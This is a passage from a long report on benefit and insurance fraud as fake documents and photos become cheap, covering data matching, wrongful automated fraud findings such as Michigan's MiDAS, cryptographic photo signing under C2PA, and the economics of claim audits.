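The clearest documented uses of AI against a public program involve dishonest providers. Minnesota's Housing Stabilization Services paid businesses to help disabled people find and keep a home. The two Philadelphia men who used ChatGPT to write client notes had recruited people at homeless shelters and in subsidized housing, and they also fabricated emails about their supposed clients. The IRS estimates that they stole about $3.5 million through claims for roughly 230 people between February 2022 and June 2025. Theirs was the first Minnesota case in which prosecutors brought charges over the use of AI in health care fraud.

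Four more men pleaded guilty in July 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud*, they signed up about 350 people for the same program, took about $2.2 million and used ChatGPT to fabricate records when asked to support their claims.

Both schemes began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI did not prompt either of them. AI made it easier to get through an audit, but it did not make claims easier to submit, because the program paid the bills without first seeing evidence of the work.

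Providers can do the same wherever an agency pays for services it doesn't see. Bagdoyan describes a former director of a child food program who inflated the number of meals served and claimed for days when the program served none. GAO's *Combating Fraud* examined 20 of the largest programs that states and local bodies run with federal money. Only five had identified their fraud risks and ranked them by likelihood, ten had listed some risks without assessing how likely they were, and five had provided no assessment.

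### What other people's records can confirm

An agency does not have to rely on a claimant's documents if it can get the same information from someone else. DWP receives earnings data from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which collects it from employers. A claimant who forges a payslip with a lower salary gains nothing if DWP uses the employer's figure. The British statistics are consistent with this, since most earnings fraud in Universal Credit involves self-employed people, who have no employer to report their income.

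The protection depends on the record being independent of the claimant. Fictitious employer schemes are one of the two most common frauds in American unemployment insurance because someone who invents the employer also controls the wage record. An agency then has to check whether the business exists, for example by looking for tax payments it made before the claim.

Until recently DWP had no comparable source of data on savings or time abroad. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets it require banks to search their own records. According to DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (May 2026), the department sends a bank a notice with criteria but no names. The bank looks for accounts that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance, adds any other accounts held by the same person, and reports those that meet the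 criteria.

For example, a notice might ask for accounts containing more than £16,000, the savings limit for Universal Credit. The bank returns the account details, the holder's name and date of birth, and how the account met the criteria. DWP cannot ask for a list of transactions or decide a claim automatically from this information alone. It has to try the system with a few banks before extending it to others.

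Bank records lack some of the information needed to detect fraud. The law excludes accounts outside the United Kingdom, so the records do not show savings held abroad, and cash earnings may never reach a bank. A balance also does not show whether a claimant lives with a partner or whether a disability has eased, which are among the main causes of fraud in the two largest benefits in the table. In *Letter from Baroness Sherlock to Lord Sikka PAFER Bill*, the minister defending the measure expected it to save up to £940 million over five years, or up to about £188 million a year, which is 2 percent of what DWP overpaid last year.

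Claimants can also have a large balance for innocent reasons. In *Benefits and banks*, an article for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, Sullivan says that they may hold money in trust for someone else, and that wages and benefits don't count as savings during the period they are meant to cover. A bank may also report landlords who receive a tenant's benefit directly. DWP has to consider what else it knows before it suspends a payment, but Sullivan says the law doesn't require it to ask the claimant first. A claimant can appeal against a decision to end a benefit, but can challenge a suspension only by asking DWP to reconsider or by going to court for judicial review.

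American agencies face tighter limits on sharing data. One state agency told GAO that state and federal laws barred it from sharing information about its clients with other programs in the same state. Congress has loosened one restriction. A law signed in February 2026, which takes effect on December 27, 2026, makes permanent an arrangement for the Social Security Administration to share its full death records with Do Not Pay, the Treasury's system for screening payments. Death records can stop a payment to someone who has died, but not one to an impostor who uses a living person's identity.

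### When the records are wrong

Official data can mislead fraud investigators. In Britain, HMRC compared Child Benefit claims with Home Office travel records to find families who had left the country. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, HMRC suspended 23,794 claims from families who seemed to have emigrated, and by April 2026 it had confirmed that 59 percent of those families were eligible.

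Some of the records showed bookings that nobody had used. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, and people who booked business trips and then changed their plans. It reports about 13,700 wrongful suspensions, 9,600 ineligible families and 500 unresolved cases.

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, and HMRC wrongly suspended payments to only 0.2 percent of them. Most of the suspensions were still mistaken, because few families had emigrated without saying so. Similarly, when fakes are rare, most of the images that a good detector flags are real. HMRC could have written to each matched family and kept paying until it had an answer.

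HMRC nevertheless has reason to regard the exercise as a success. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports estimated savings of £60 million, or £14 for every pound spent. The government usually expects at least £3. But the savings were less than half of the £128 million HMRC had assumed for the year, and HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants, nearly one for every suspended claim. A return on investment includes the cost of answering those calls, but not the harm to a family that couldn't pay its rent while it waited for its money. The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC had struck the wrong balance but should not give up on such methods, and The Detail reports that the scheme will resume.

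In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software, known as MiDAS, that compared claimants' statements with employers' wage records and could issue fraud accusations without human review. The software often spread a worker's earnings evenly over several weeks, so someone who had earned wages early in a quarter and claimed benefits later appeared to have done both at once. It sent questions to online accounts that many people had stopped checking, and counted a failure to reply as an admission. The agency demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the sum, and seized wages and tax refunds.

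Michigan stopped the automatic fraud findings in 2015 and reviewed the cases. The software had decided 40,195 of them alone, and 85 percent of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44 percent of those were still wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by some of the people it had accused.

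Employers' wage records can expose a forged payslip, and in Michigan they were mostly accurate. People were harmed because the software drew wrong conclusions from those records and the agency made the accused prove their innocence. A more cautious agency would have sent the worker the employer's figures, asked which weeks they covered and waited for a reply before imposing a penalty.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefit. It often demanded the whole benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because a parent had failed to document a small part of the childcare costs. It also used nationality in a system for choosing which claims to check. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that officials, ministers, lawmakers and judges had all failed these families, and the government resigned the following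 month. The authorities have since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000.

The Dutch demands for repayment resemble the English forfeiture rule for padded insurance claims. A rule of this kind makes a wrong accusation very costly for the accused. An insurance customer usually loses the money from one claim, whereas Dutch parents had to repay years of childcare support that they had already spent.

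### People who give up

Stricter checks can also leave people without benefits even when no one accuses them of anything, because some don't finish the application and others cannot complete a review. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, studied Indiana after it replaced local caseworkers with call centers and online processing in some counties. A year later, enrollment had fallen by 15 percent in food assistance, 24 percent in cash welfare and 4 percent in Medicaid. Needier recipients were more likely to drop out.

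In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Deshpande and Li examined what happened when the Social Security Administration closed field offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, the number of recipients fell by 16 percent and applications fell by 10 percent, so the closures must have disproportionately kept out people who would have qualified. The effect was largest for people with little education and moderately severe conditions.

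Neither study tested identity checks or responses to synthetic media, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a selfie or a visit to the post office. But an agency that stops trusting emailed documents will probably add such steps, and it can lose eligible claimants even if the steps are very good at stopping impostors.

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a benefit and 2,000 of them are impostors. A new check stops 90 percent of the impostors but leads 5 percent of the genuine applicants to give up. The agency avoids 1,800 false claims, but 4,900 people who should have been paid get nothing. Both effects reduce its spending, so an agency that judges the check by money saved would count those 4,900 people as part of its success.

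## Proving when and how a picture was taken

Capture-time attestation gives genuine photographs a proof of origin that generated pictures lack, rather than looking for signs of fakery. When someone takes a photograph, their phone or an app on it makes a cryptographic record that shows which device took the picture, when, and whether anyone has changed it since. This takes much less effort than a trip to the post office, which puts off some people who qualify for a benefit.

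### From the shutter to the claims file

Suppose the driver with the dented door photographs it with the camera built into her insurer's app. The app saves the picture along with the time, the type of device and usually the place. It then calculates a hash, a short code derived from the whole file that would change if a single pixel did. The phone signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that never leaves a protected chip. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the private key can produce it.

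When the file arrives, the insurer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. A mismatch means the picture or its details have changed. The software also reads a certificate in which a recognized authority vouches that the key belongs to a genuine app on a genuine device. If the driver cropped the picture in an editing program that supports signing, the file contains a signed note of the crop.

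A watermark only marks a picture as AI output, and detection software only estimates how likely a picture is to be fake. A signature check is narrower in scope, but it shows definitively whether a file is the same one that a trusted device signed.

The record's reliability depends on how well the device prevents its own user from tampering. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how Google's Pixel 10 phones are designed to prevent this. Google issues a certificate only after checking that the phone is genuine, that it started up securely and that the request comes from the real camera app. The phone takes the time from a protected clock that the user can't reset and that keeps running offline as long as the phone stays powered.

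With the iPhone 18 Pro's Reference Image feature, the camera sensor signs the raw pixel data before the phone's other software receives it (Apple, 2026). Apple's servers then turn the data into a viewable picture and sign the result. To establish when the picture was taken, the phone collects a signed time token about every 15 minutes and another after the photograph. The picture must have been taken between the last token before it and the one after. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, notes that the system doesn't rely on location, which can be inaccurate and can compromise privacy. An insurer that wants to know where a ceiling collapsed would need another source.

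### The C2PA standard

Most other signing systems follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body hosted by the Linux Foundation. Its signed records, called Content Credentials, are stored in the file and can list how it was made, which tools edited it and whether any of them used AI. The standard covers PDFs and office documents as well as pictures, video and audio.

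C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes three results of checking a picture's credentials. "Valid" credentials are intact, but the signer may be unknown to C2PA. "Trusted" credentials are intact and come from a signer on C2PA's list. The third result is that the file has no credentials, either because the device never made any or because they were lost later, for example when someone took a screenshot or saved the picture again in a program that discards them. An insurer should accept only trusted credentials as proof, since a fraudster could sign a generated picture with their own key and get a valid result.

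A credential that mentions AI doesn't prove deceit either. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) describes one scenario from a Microsoft study, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), in which an attacker makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph so that an accurate label casts doubt on it. An honest claimant could cause the same doubt by accident. If a driver used an AI tool to remove a passer-by from a photograph of her dented door, the credential would record an AI edit even though the dent was unchanged. Apple's approach makes such cases easier to sort out because the unedited reference image is kept with the edited photograph, so a handler can compare the two.

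The same study modeled 60 combinations of signed records, watermarks and fingerprints, which match a picture to a stored copy by its general appearance. Only 20 gave high-confidence results, according to The Decoder. Those required either an intact C2PA record that matched the file or a watermark that led to such a record in external storage. An insurer therefore has to keep the original file from the moment of capture, which is easier when customers take pictures in its app than when they email them.

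### Which devices sign

The Pixel 10 automatically signs every JPEG photograph taken with its built-in camera app. In May 2026 Google announced credentials for video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 (Jetstream, 2026). Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones add credentials to pictures generated or edited with Samsung's AI tools, according to Android Authority. These credentials help to identify AI pictures but don't prove where an ordinary photograph came from.

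Owners of an iPhone 18 Pro have to switch on the special mode before taking the picture. According to Apple's press release (2026), the phone starts at $1,199, the mode was not available in China at launch, and owners in the European Union could view reference images but not take them.

Dedicated cameras that sign their pictures are becoming available outside newsrooms. In August 2025, *Google brings Content Credentials to phones for the first time* reported that some Leica models could sign pictures out of the box, while Nikon and Sony offered the feature only to news agencies. GadgetBond's *Sony launches Camera Verify to prove photo authenticity* (2026) describes a service launched in December 2026 that lets photographers prove a picture came from a compatible Sony camera. But few people use a professional camera to photograph a leaking ceiling for an insurance claim. By May 2026, C2PA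 had approved 54 products from 31 companies, including software that only reads credentials.

### Insurers' own capture apps

Insurers can collect authenticated pictures from the phones their customers already own. Truepic, which sells image authentication, has connected its system to Verisk claims software that adjusters already use. According to Truepic, the adjuster requests an inspection, and the customer opens a link on a phone and follows prompts to take the pictures. The system then seals the files cryptographically and runs more than 50 checks on them before they enter the claim file. In September, Truepic (2026) announced that it was extending the service to Canadian insurers through a data portal. MomentProof (2026), a competitor, announced that the insurer AXA was using its product to certify images, video and voice recordings for claims.

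No insurer appears to have published how such a system affected its fraud losses. The closest evidence is Truepic's *Accelerating underwriting in jewelry and high value property with authenticity and security*, which covers 30,000 inspections of valuables for insurance applications rather than claims. Customers completed 22,650 of the inspections, in an average of 2.4 days instead of the previous seven, and never took the pictures for the other 7,350. Truepic's system flagged 530 of the completed inspections, or 2.34 percent, as suspicious.

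Truepic says it helped prevent $9.4 million of fraud. To reach that figure, it assumed that 10 percent of the people who dropped out were suspicious, although its clients reported that most of them had found a better deal elsewhere. It added those 735 people to the 530 it had flagged and multiplied the total by an average policy of about $7,500, as if each would have ended in a false claim for the full amount. Truepic did not report how many flags proved correct. If the system wrongly flags 2 percent of honest customers, about 450 of the 530 flags were false alarms.

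The largest published trial in claims comes from outside insurance. OtterBox, which makes phone cases, used Truepic's camera for more than 100,000 warranty and protection-plan claims in under four months, according to Truepic (2026). Coverager's *OtterBox adopts Truepic for warranty claims* adds that customers needed less than a minute on average and that verified claims could skip manual photo review. Ordinary customers can therefore use such a camera quickly, but these figures don't measure whether false claims fell.

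### Four claims and what a signature proves

A signed photograph can still show staged damage. If someone dents a door with a hammer, photographs it in the insurer's app and reports a collision, the signature is valid because the photograph and the dent are both real. Wu and colleagues note in their review that credentials can document how a file was made but cannot verify that an event occurred. Photographs of the staged collisions that Allianz reports would also pass the signature check.

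A cheat can also photograph one damaged object for many claims. Truepic calls this the "golden part" and gives the example of a damaged tire that appears in claim after claim. Each picture is new, authentic and correctly dated, so only a comparison between claims would reveal that the tire is the same.

In the second test, someone generates a picture of damage and photographs it on a screen. The signature is again valid because the camera did record what was in front of it, but it doesn't prove that the damage was real. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection as soon as Apple published its design. Gregory points out that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis looks for pictures of screens. Truepic's checks do, but such a check estimates a probability, as a detector does, and Truepic hasn't published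 its error rates in these announcements.

The third test is old damage presented as new. A driver with a two-year-old dent in a car door buys a policy, waits a month, photographs the dent and claims for a recent accident. The signature correctly dates the picture but doesn't show how old the dent is. It does stop the simpler trick of sending in an old photograph with a changed date, which *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes as something AI cannot reliably detect. To catch the old dent, the insurer would need a signed photograph of the door from the day the policy began. Jewelry insurers already collect such pictures, and a car insurer could ask for four photographs of the car when the policy starts.

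If an honest claimant has an old phone, her picture has no credentials for the insurer to check. Succinct's *Insurance Claim Verification*, which markets a signing camera for insurers' apps, proposes to flag "suspicious or unverifiable photos" together. Insurers should keep the two groups separate, because a file whose hash no longer matches its signature needs an explanation, while most phones have always produced unsigned pictures.

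A link to the insurer's camera solves part of the problem if the old phone can open it, but the resulting signature may be weaker. Lynch and Hanna say that an app can reach the highest C2PA security level only on a phone with the necessary chips. An insurer that accepts weaker signatures includes more honest customers but also lets cheats use phones that are easier to attack.

### When the signing device fails

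A signature can also be valid on a picture that no camera took. Apple argues that systems that sign an image after processing it are vulnerable to false pixel data inserted before signing and to a compromised operating system. Apple is criticizing its competitors, but Lynch and Hanna also acknowledge that Google's protection depends on the phone having current security updates. According to imgkey, an anonymous tracking site, one camera maker had to suspend its signing service in 2025 and restored it with corrected firmware.

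Device makers can withdraw trust from a device after a failure. Apple also scores whether each sensor's pictures have the expected physical characteristics, and can revoke every picture a suspicious sensor has produced. An insurer may already have paid by then, so it should keep the signed files and test them again when a maker announces a problem, to find out which past claims were affected.

### What signing does to the cost of cheating

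Attestation raises the fabrication cost *f* of a damage photograph again, because the cheat now needs a real damaged object or a way past the checks. Suppose finding or making a damaged object costs €200. With the usual penalty of three times the payment, the critical detection probability falls from 25 percent to 21 percent for an invented claim of €1,284, and to 8 percent for one of €300.

Signing therefore helps most with invented claims that are too small to investigate. It helps less when the cheat can reuse the object. If one broken tire supports ten claims, the cost per claim is €20, and the critical probability for a €300 claim rises back to 23 percent. Photographing a screen costs even less, but it works only if the insurer's checks miss it.

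Attestation has less effect on exaggerated claims. It prevents the driver from making her dent look deeper in an editing app, but she can still include an old scratch on the same panel, and a customer whose laptop really broke can still claim that it was a more expensive model. Much padding also happens in documents. Miss A's dispute centred on an altered invoice, and signing a photograph of an invoice doesn't show that the invoice is genuine. Garages and shops could sign their invoices, since the C2PA standard covers documents, but thousands of small businesses would have to adopt it.

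Insurers should audit some signed claims at random. Based on the figures above, they would still need to catch about one in five signed false claims of average size. Paying signed claims without further review, as OtterBox does for the photo check, would give honest customers a good reason to use the camera, because they would get their money sooner. But it would also create the kind of low-risk option that Das and colleagues warn about.

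### How common signing has to be

A missing signature is weak evidence of fraud while most honest customers send unsigned pictures. As more honest customers sign, unsigned pictures become more suspicious, which gives other honest customers more reason to sign. Economists call this a network effect, and early adopters see little of its benefit.

In this example, an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 contain fakes, and we assume at first that no fake carries a signature. The insurer runs the example detector from earlier only on the unsigned pictures. The detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest claims.

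| Honest claimants who sign | Unsigned claims that contain fakes | Honest claims wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1,960 | 48% |
| 50% | 4% | 980 | 65% |
| 90% | 17% | 196 | 90% |
| 95% | 29% | 98 | 95% |
| 99% | 67% | about 20 | 99% |

The second column matters for an insurer that treats a missing signature alone as a red flag. A full audit at €280 pays for itself only if at least 22 percent of the audited claims are false, and unsigned claims reach that level when about 93 percent of honest customers sign. If half as many signed, an insurer that audited every unsigned claim would investigate tens of thousands of honest people for little return.

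Signatures are useful much sooner for clearing honest claims. If half of honest customers sign their pictures and the insurer stops running the detector on signed ones, false alarms halve. But if a quarter of the fakes arrive as signed photographs of a screen, the insurer pays those 500 claims plus the 150 unsigned fakes that the detector misses. Running the same detector on everything would have missed only 200 fakes, assuming it worked equally well on pictures of screens. A cautious insurer would keep running a cheap detector on signed pictures too.

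Phone makers control how quickly signing spreads among ordinary photographs, and Apple has so far limited it to people who buy an expensive model and choose the mode. An insurer that sends a camera link with every claim could reach a high adoption rate among its own customers within months. The insurer's app is therefore the more practical way to reach the bottom rows of the table, at least for damage a customer can still photograph.

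### Who bears the cost

If the capture service costs €1 per claim, 100,000 claims cost €100,000, which the insurer recovers by stopping 78 false claims of average size. If 10 percent of honest customers can't produce a signed picture and a handler spends an hour on each at €40, those cases cost another €392,000. An insurer that budgets only for the software will be tempted to refuse these customers or leave them waiting.

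Refusal would be especially unfair if the people without suitable phones are mostly older customers, since baby boomers were less willing to edit evidence than any other generation in Verisk's survey. Ibrahim, who works for Truepic, argues that AI systems should make consequential decisions only on authenticated pictures, though he accepts that authentication will take time to become universal. His rule is reasonable for automatic settlement as long as claims with unsigned pictures go to a person instead of being rejected. Debevoise also warns insurers not to overcorrect by delaying or wrongly denying legitimate claims.

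Signing can also protect honest customers, who can point to a trusted signature if a claims handler suspects their picture is fake. *Woodgate & Clark’s Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports a British claims investigator’s concern that people are dismissing real evidence as synthetic. The concern is plausible, because untrained viewers in the experiment by Tan and colleagues rejected more than a third of genuine photographs.

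Protecting photographers' privacy can make fraud harder to detect. The Pixel 10 uses a new key for each photograph so that nobody can link two pictures to the same phone, and Apple's system has the same aim. This protects people who publish photographs anonymously, but it also means that the signatures wouldn't show that ten claims came from one phone. An insurer's app can keep a device identifier and link the claims. Truepic's *Case study* credits shared data of this kind with stopping 2,000 claims worth $1 million at one unnamed company, an average of $500 each. The customer gives up some privacy, because the insurer learns which phone she uses and where she was standing. The insurer needs the location for a roof claim, where it already knows the address, but not for a claim for a cracked phone screen.

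### Things that nobody photographed for a claim

An insurer's camera can't photograph a ring that has been stolen. The owner can offer only pictures taken before the theft for other reasons, often years earlier. The burglary victim with the lost laptop receipt has the same problem. Neither expected to need evidence, and neither could meet a rule requiring signed pictures, even if they owned the newest phone at the time of the burglary.

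Phones that sign photos automatically could slowly fix this. In a few years, a Pixel owner who loses a ring might have a signed birthday photo that shows it, and the trusted timestamp would let an insurer check the credentials even after the certificate expired. The owner would need to keep the original file, because a copy sent through a messaging app may have lost its credentials. Apple's mode would help much less, because few people will switch it on for a birthday party.

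Customers can also photograph valuables when they buy the policy, as the jewelry insurers ask them to. A signed picture from that day is good evidence that a ring existed and that the customer had it. It can't show that she still owned the ring when she reported the theft, or that a thief took it.

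## How claims may be decided when photographs and papers prove less

An insurer needs evidence from someone other than the owner to find out whether a ring was stolen. The same applies to any loss once convincing fake photographs and documents cost almost nothing to make.

The value of outside evidence depends on how often an audit catches a lie. *Audit Competition in Insurance Oligopolies* (Boccard and Legros, 2002) models a fraud and audit game similar to Schiller's, except that audits sometimes fail. If audits become less accurate, the insurer must audit more often to deter cheating. It also tolerates more fraud, because each audit recovers less on average. With the European insurer's figures and a threefold penalty, audits that catch only half of the lies double both the audit rate, from 25 to 50 percent, and the false share, from 22 to 44 percent. Asking the claimant for more paperwork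 is becoming a less accurate audit.

### Records from cars and tradespeople

Many cars record speed, location and impacts, and some send this data, known as telematics, to an insurer. PTOLEMUS's *Telematics data is the one piece of claims evidence AI cannot fabricate* (2026) argues that AI-made evidence raises the value of data captured before anyone files a claim. The title goes too far, because a person who can edit a photograph can also edit a data file. Telematics data is hard to fake mainly when it reaches the insurer without passing through the claimant's hands.

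Data recorded by a car can expose an invented collision, or a real one that happened before the policy began. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5724069* (2025), an inspector found that neither the damage to Mr G's car nor the information in its onboard computer fitted his account, and the ombudsman accepted the insurer's refusal to pay. Cameras can also expose a false injury claim. Clyde & Co's *Porsche driver’s £74,000 claim derailed by dashcam footage* (2025) describes a man who said he was hurt when a lorry clipped the parked Porsche he was sitting in. The footage showed him standing in the bushes beside the road.

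Sensors do not stop staged collisions, because the impact is real, and they cannot tell an old scratch from a new one. The insurer also pays for devices or data, and the customer gives up some privacy, since the insurer may learn where she drives every day. An honest driver may have no recording because her car is older, or because it was hit gently by a shopping trolley or dented by hail. An insurer that treated a missing recording as a sign of fraud would suspect all of these people.

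A repairer's records are cheaper to check. They can show whether a garage did the work on an invoice, or when a customer first reported a problem. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6065086*, Mr R and his insurer disagreed about whether he had contacted a boiler company before the date he said he discovered a leak. An insurer can test such an account by calling the company, unless the company is part of the fraud. But some honest people may lack these records because they mend things themselves, pay cash to a trader who keeps poor books, or hire a builder who later goes out of business.

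### Visits and live video

A visit can reveal what a claimant's photographs leave out. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5828966*, Ms D sent an invoice and pictures for work that included a new ceiling. A senior adjuster visited and doubted that the ceiling had been replaced, and the insurer refused the claim as fraudulent. Ms D replied that the pictures proved that substantial work had been done and that her lodger had been at home when the ceiling went up.

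Visits block claims based on invented damage or edited pictures of real damage, but not claims for damage that the claimant caused on purpose. At the €150 a visit assumed earlier, they are too expensive for most small claims. They also have to happen quickly. Mr G blamed the mold in his car on the three months between the incident and the inspection. An honest family that throws out a soaked carpet before the adjuster arrives has nothing left to show, and neither does a theft victim.

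On a live video call, a handler can ask the claimant to walk around the car, touch the dent or open the cupboard under the leaking pipe. Preparing for unpredictable requests takes more work than generating a few pictures. A 15-minute call costs €10 if the handler's time costs €40 an hour. Calling all 100,000 claimants in the earlier example would cost €1 million, which the insurer would recover if the calls exposed all 2,000 fakes and each was worth at least €500. Calling only the 3,760 claimants whom the example detector flags would lower the break-even value to about €50 per fake claim, after counting the cost of the software.

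Live video is not proof either. Wood, in *Sword of Damocles falls*, describes the 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup, in which criminals used AI-generated video and audio to impersonate executives on a conference call and obtained US$25 million. A kitchen that the caller has to walk through may be harder to fake than a face, but insurers should not assume it will stay difficult. Live calls also exclude people with poor connections or no smartphone, and they do little to verify a claim for a lost suitcase.

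### Repairs, replacements and larger deductibles

An insurer can also reduce the gain from a successful lie by repairing or replacing items instead of paying cash. A driver who edits a photograph of a dent gains nothing if the insurer has the car repaired. If the claim is invented, a replacement is worth only what the cheat can sell it for. Suppose a false claim for a €1,284 camera produces a replacement that resells for half that. If the penalty is still three times the original value, the critical detection probability falls from 25 to 14 percent.

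Repairing or replacing items instead of paying cash does little to stop a customer who owned a basic laptop from claiming for an expensive one to use herself. It also shifts some of the fraud risk from customers to repairers, who might bill for work that a car did not need. Approved garages risk losing the insurer's business if they do. Honest customers lose some choice, and a replacement may be a poor substitute for a grandmother's ring. Some losses, such as a canceled holiday, can only be settled in money.

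A larger deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, removes the smallest claims, which are the ones cheap fakes encourage most. With a €500 deductible, inventing damage to a €300 phone is pointless. But a cheat who can choose the size of the loss can add €500 to it, and so can a customer with a real loss who resents paying the deductible. A driver with a €1,400 repair bill would receive €900, but with a false estimate for €1,900 she would receive the full €1,400.

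Larger deductibles lower premiums for everyone, but honest customers who have losses pay for part of the savings. A household that can't afford a €500 deductible may leave its insured car unrepaired.

### Insurance that pays on a measurement

Parametric insurance pays without evidence from the claimant. The contract names a measurement, its source and a payment. For example, a homeowner might receive £2,000 whenever the nearest official weather station records a gust above 80 miles an hour. Faked photographs can't change the payment, so a fraudster would have to tamper with the weather station or its data.

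The measurement does not always match the loss, which insurers call basis risk. Suppose 1,000 homes have this policy and a storm with gusts of 82 miles an hour damages 300 of them. The insurer pays £2 million, of which £1.4 million goes to people without damage. A later storm reaches 78 miles an hour at the weather station and damages 100 homes, and the insurer pays nothing. A family with £9,000 of roof damage gets £2,000 after the first storm and nothing after the second.

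Parametric cover pays some people who have no damage, which makes each pound of useful cover more expensive, although the insurer saves on adjusters and disputes. More weather stations and several payment levels would reduce the mismatch between payments and losses. The approach suits losses that closely follow something an independent body already measures, such as a drought or a late flight. No such body measures burglaries in a particular house, so parametric cover could replace only a small part of ordinary home and car insurance. It also works better as quick cash after a disaster than as full compensation.

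### Which claims to check

For most claims, the insurer still has to decide how much checking to do. The simplest rule is to settle claims under a set amount automatically, though a known limit attracts false claims just below it.

Random checks below the limit reduce that attraction, but full audits are too expensive for this. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 claims below its limit, averaging €300. To reach the critical detection probability of 25 percent through full audits, it would have to spend €7 million to protect €30 million of payments. If it instead made €10 phone calls to garages and shops, and half of the calls about false claims exposed the lie, it would need 50,000 calls, costing €500,000. Fewer calls might be enough, since many people are reluctant to cheat anyway. However, some small claims don't involve anyone the insurer could call.

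Müller, Schmeiser and Wagner (2016), in *The Impact of Auditing Strategies on Insurers’ Profitability*, studied which sizes of claim an insurer should audit when every audit costs the same. They simulated 500,000 losses per period. One customer in five was willing to pad a claim. These customers claimed twice their actual loss, but never padded a claim above a personal ceiling, which started 10 percent above the average loss. The insurer audited claims within a size band, setting the top slightly above the largest fraud it had caught and the bottom wherever it maximized profit. After each period, the customers got a rough signal of how the band had moved and adjusted their ceilings.

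In the simulations, mid-value claims were the ones worth auditing. Auditing a small claim would cost more than it could save. When an audit cost 5 percent of the average loss, the lower limit for auditing was about the average loss. When it cost 30 percent, the limit was 1.39 times the average. At the European insurer's average of €1,284, these audits would cost €64 and €385, and the lower limits would be about €1,280 and €1,780.

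The case for ignoring large claims is much weaker, because it follows from the assumption that cheats avoid them because they fear an audit. When Müller and colleagues also made the insurer audit every claim above 1.5 times the average loss, its profit fell by 2 percent because those audits found no fraud. They concede that a real insurer would be unlikely to pay very large claims without checking them, and that it would have to audit them if customers found out that it didn't.

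Synthetic media also make other assumptions in the model less realistic. The model assumes that every false claim starts from a real loss of a certain size, but a person who invents the loss can choose any amount, including one outside the band. It also assumes that every audit finds the truth. The finding about small claims is more robust, but it applies to expensive audits, and the phone calls in the previous example would still pay for themselves on smaller claims.

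If an insurer that detects padding pays the real loss instead of refusing the whole claim, the band starts 11 to 16 percent higher, because each audit saves less. American insurers often pay the undisputed part, so they have less reason than British ones to investigate padding on mid-value claims. Insurers can also choose which claims to investigate by type of loss. Müller and colleagues mention damaged windscreens and thefts from inside cars as claims people are especially likely to inflate.

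### What insurers have changed

A study cited in Gen Re's *Deepfakes in Insurance Fraud* found that insurers' reliance on photographs and similar media had doubled since the pandemic, but only 20 percent of respondents had acted against altered images. Insurers have since begun to respond, mainly by adding software. Aviva, for example, uses analytics and AI tools under human oversight to stop suspect claims.

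Australian insurers are also pooling their claims data. In November 2025 the Insurance Council of Australia announced a shared platform that EXL and Shift Technology would start building in early 2026 (*ICA, EXL and Shift launch new collaboration to build insurance fraud detection*). The platform is designed to alert investigators to suspicious patterns across insurers, beginning with car claims. The council's members write about 85 percent of the country's general insurance. Participants agreed to encrypt the data, limit who can see it and accept legal oversight. Shift already works with insurers' associations in Britain, France, Canada, Hong Kong and Singapore.

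Wood reports that the system is now moving into pet, travel and home contents insurance. Andrew Gill, who runs the council's counter-fraud work, told a conference that criminals had been sending the same damage photographs and claims for the same vehicles to several insurers. He described the criminals as "very organised but not particularly sophisticated". By combining records, insurers also found a house that lightning had supposedly struck 41 times. Gill said privacy law had never barred insurers from cooperating, though many had believed it did.

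A shared database can catch a claimant who repeats a story to a new insurer. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6215321*, an insurer suspected that Mrs L had already used her photographs of water damage in claims with her previous insurer. It refused her claims and canceled her policy, and the Service's investigator saw no reason to overturn those decisions. A shared database cannot catch a first false claim. Generative tools also let a fraud ring make a new picture for every insurer, so matching photographs will catch fewer false claims over time. Matching vehicles, addresses and bank accounts should remain effective for longer.

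Australian insurers identified about A$250 million of fraud in motor and home insurance in a year, and the joint work found another A$50 million. Wood says the insurers detect fraud in about 1 percent of claims, compared with 5 percent in Britain, and infers that much more goes undetected. That may be right, but Australia could also have less fraud, or its insurers could use a narrower definition. Insurance Business' *AI fraud arms race forces insurers and brokers* reports that the council also wants brokers, who arrange insurance for customers, to report inconsistencies they notice. A broker's mistake could then put honest customers under suspicion, and a shared system would pass the mistake on to other insurers.

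### What each side has to prove

Software and shared records will sometimes cast suspicion on honest people, which adds to the worry O'Hanlon reported about genuine footage being dismissed as AI. The ombudsman decisions below concern dates, metadata and disputed accidents rather than AI, but their reasoning should also apply to suspected fakes.

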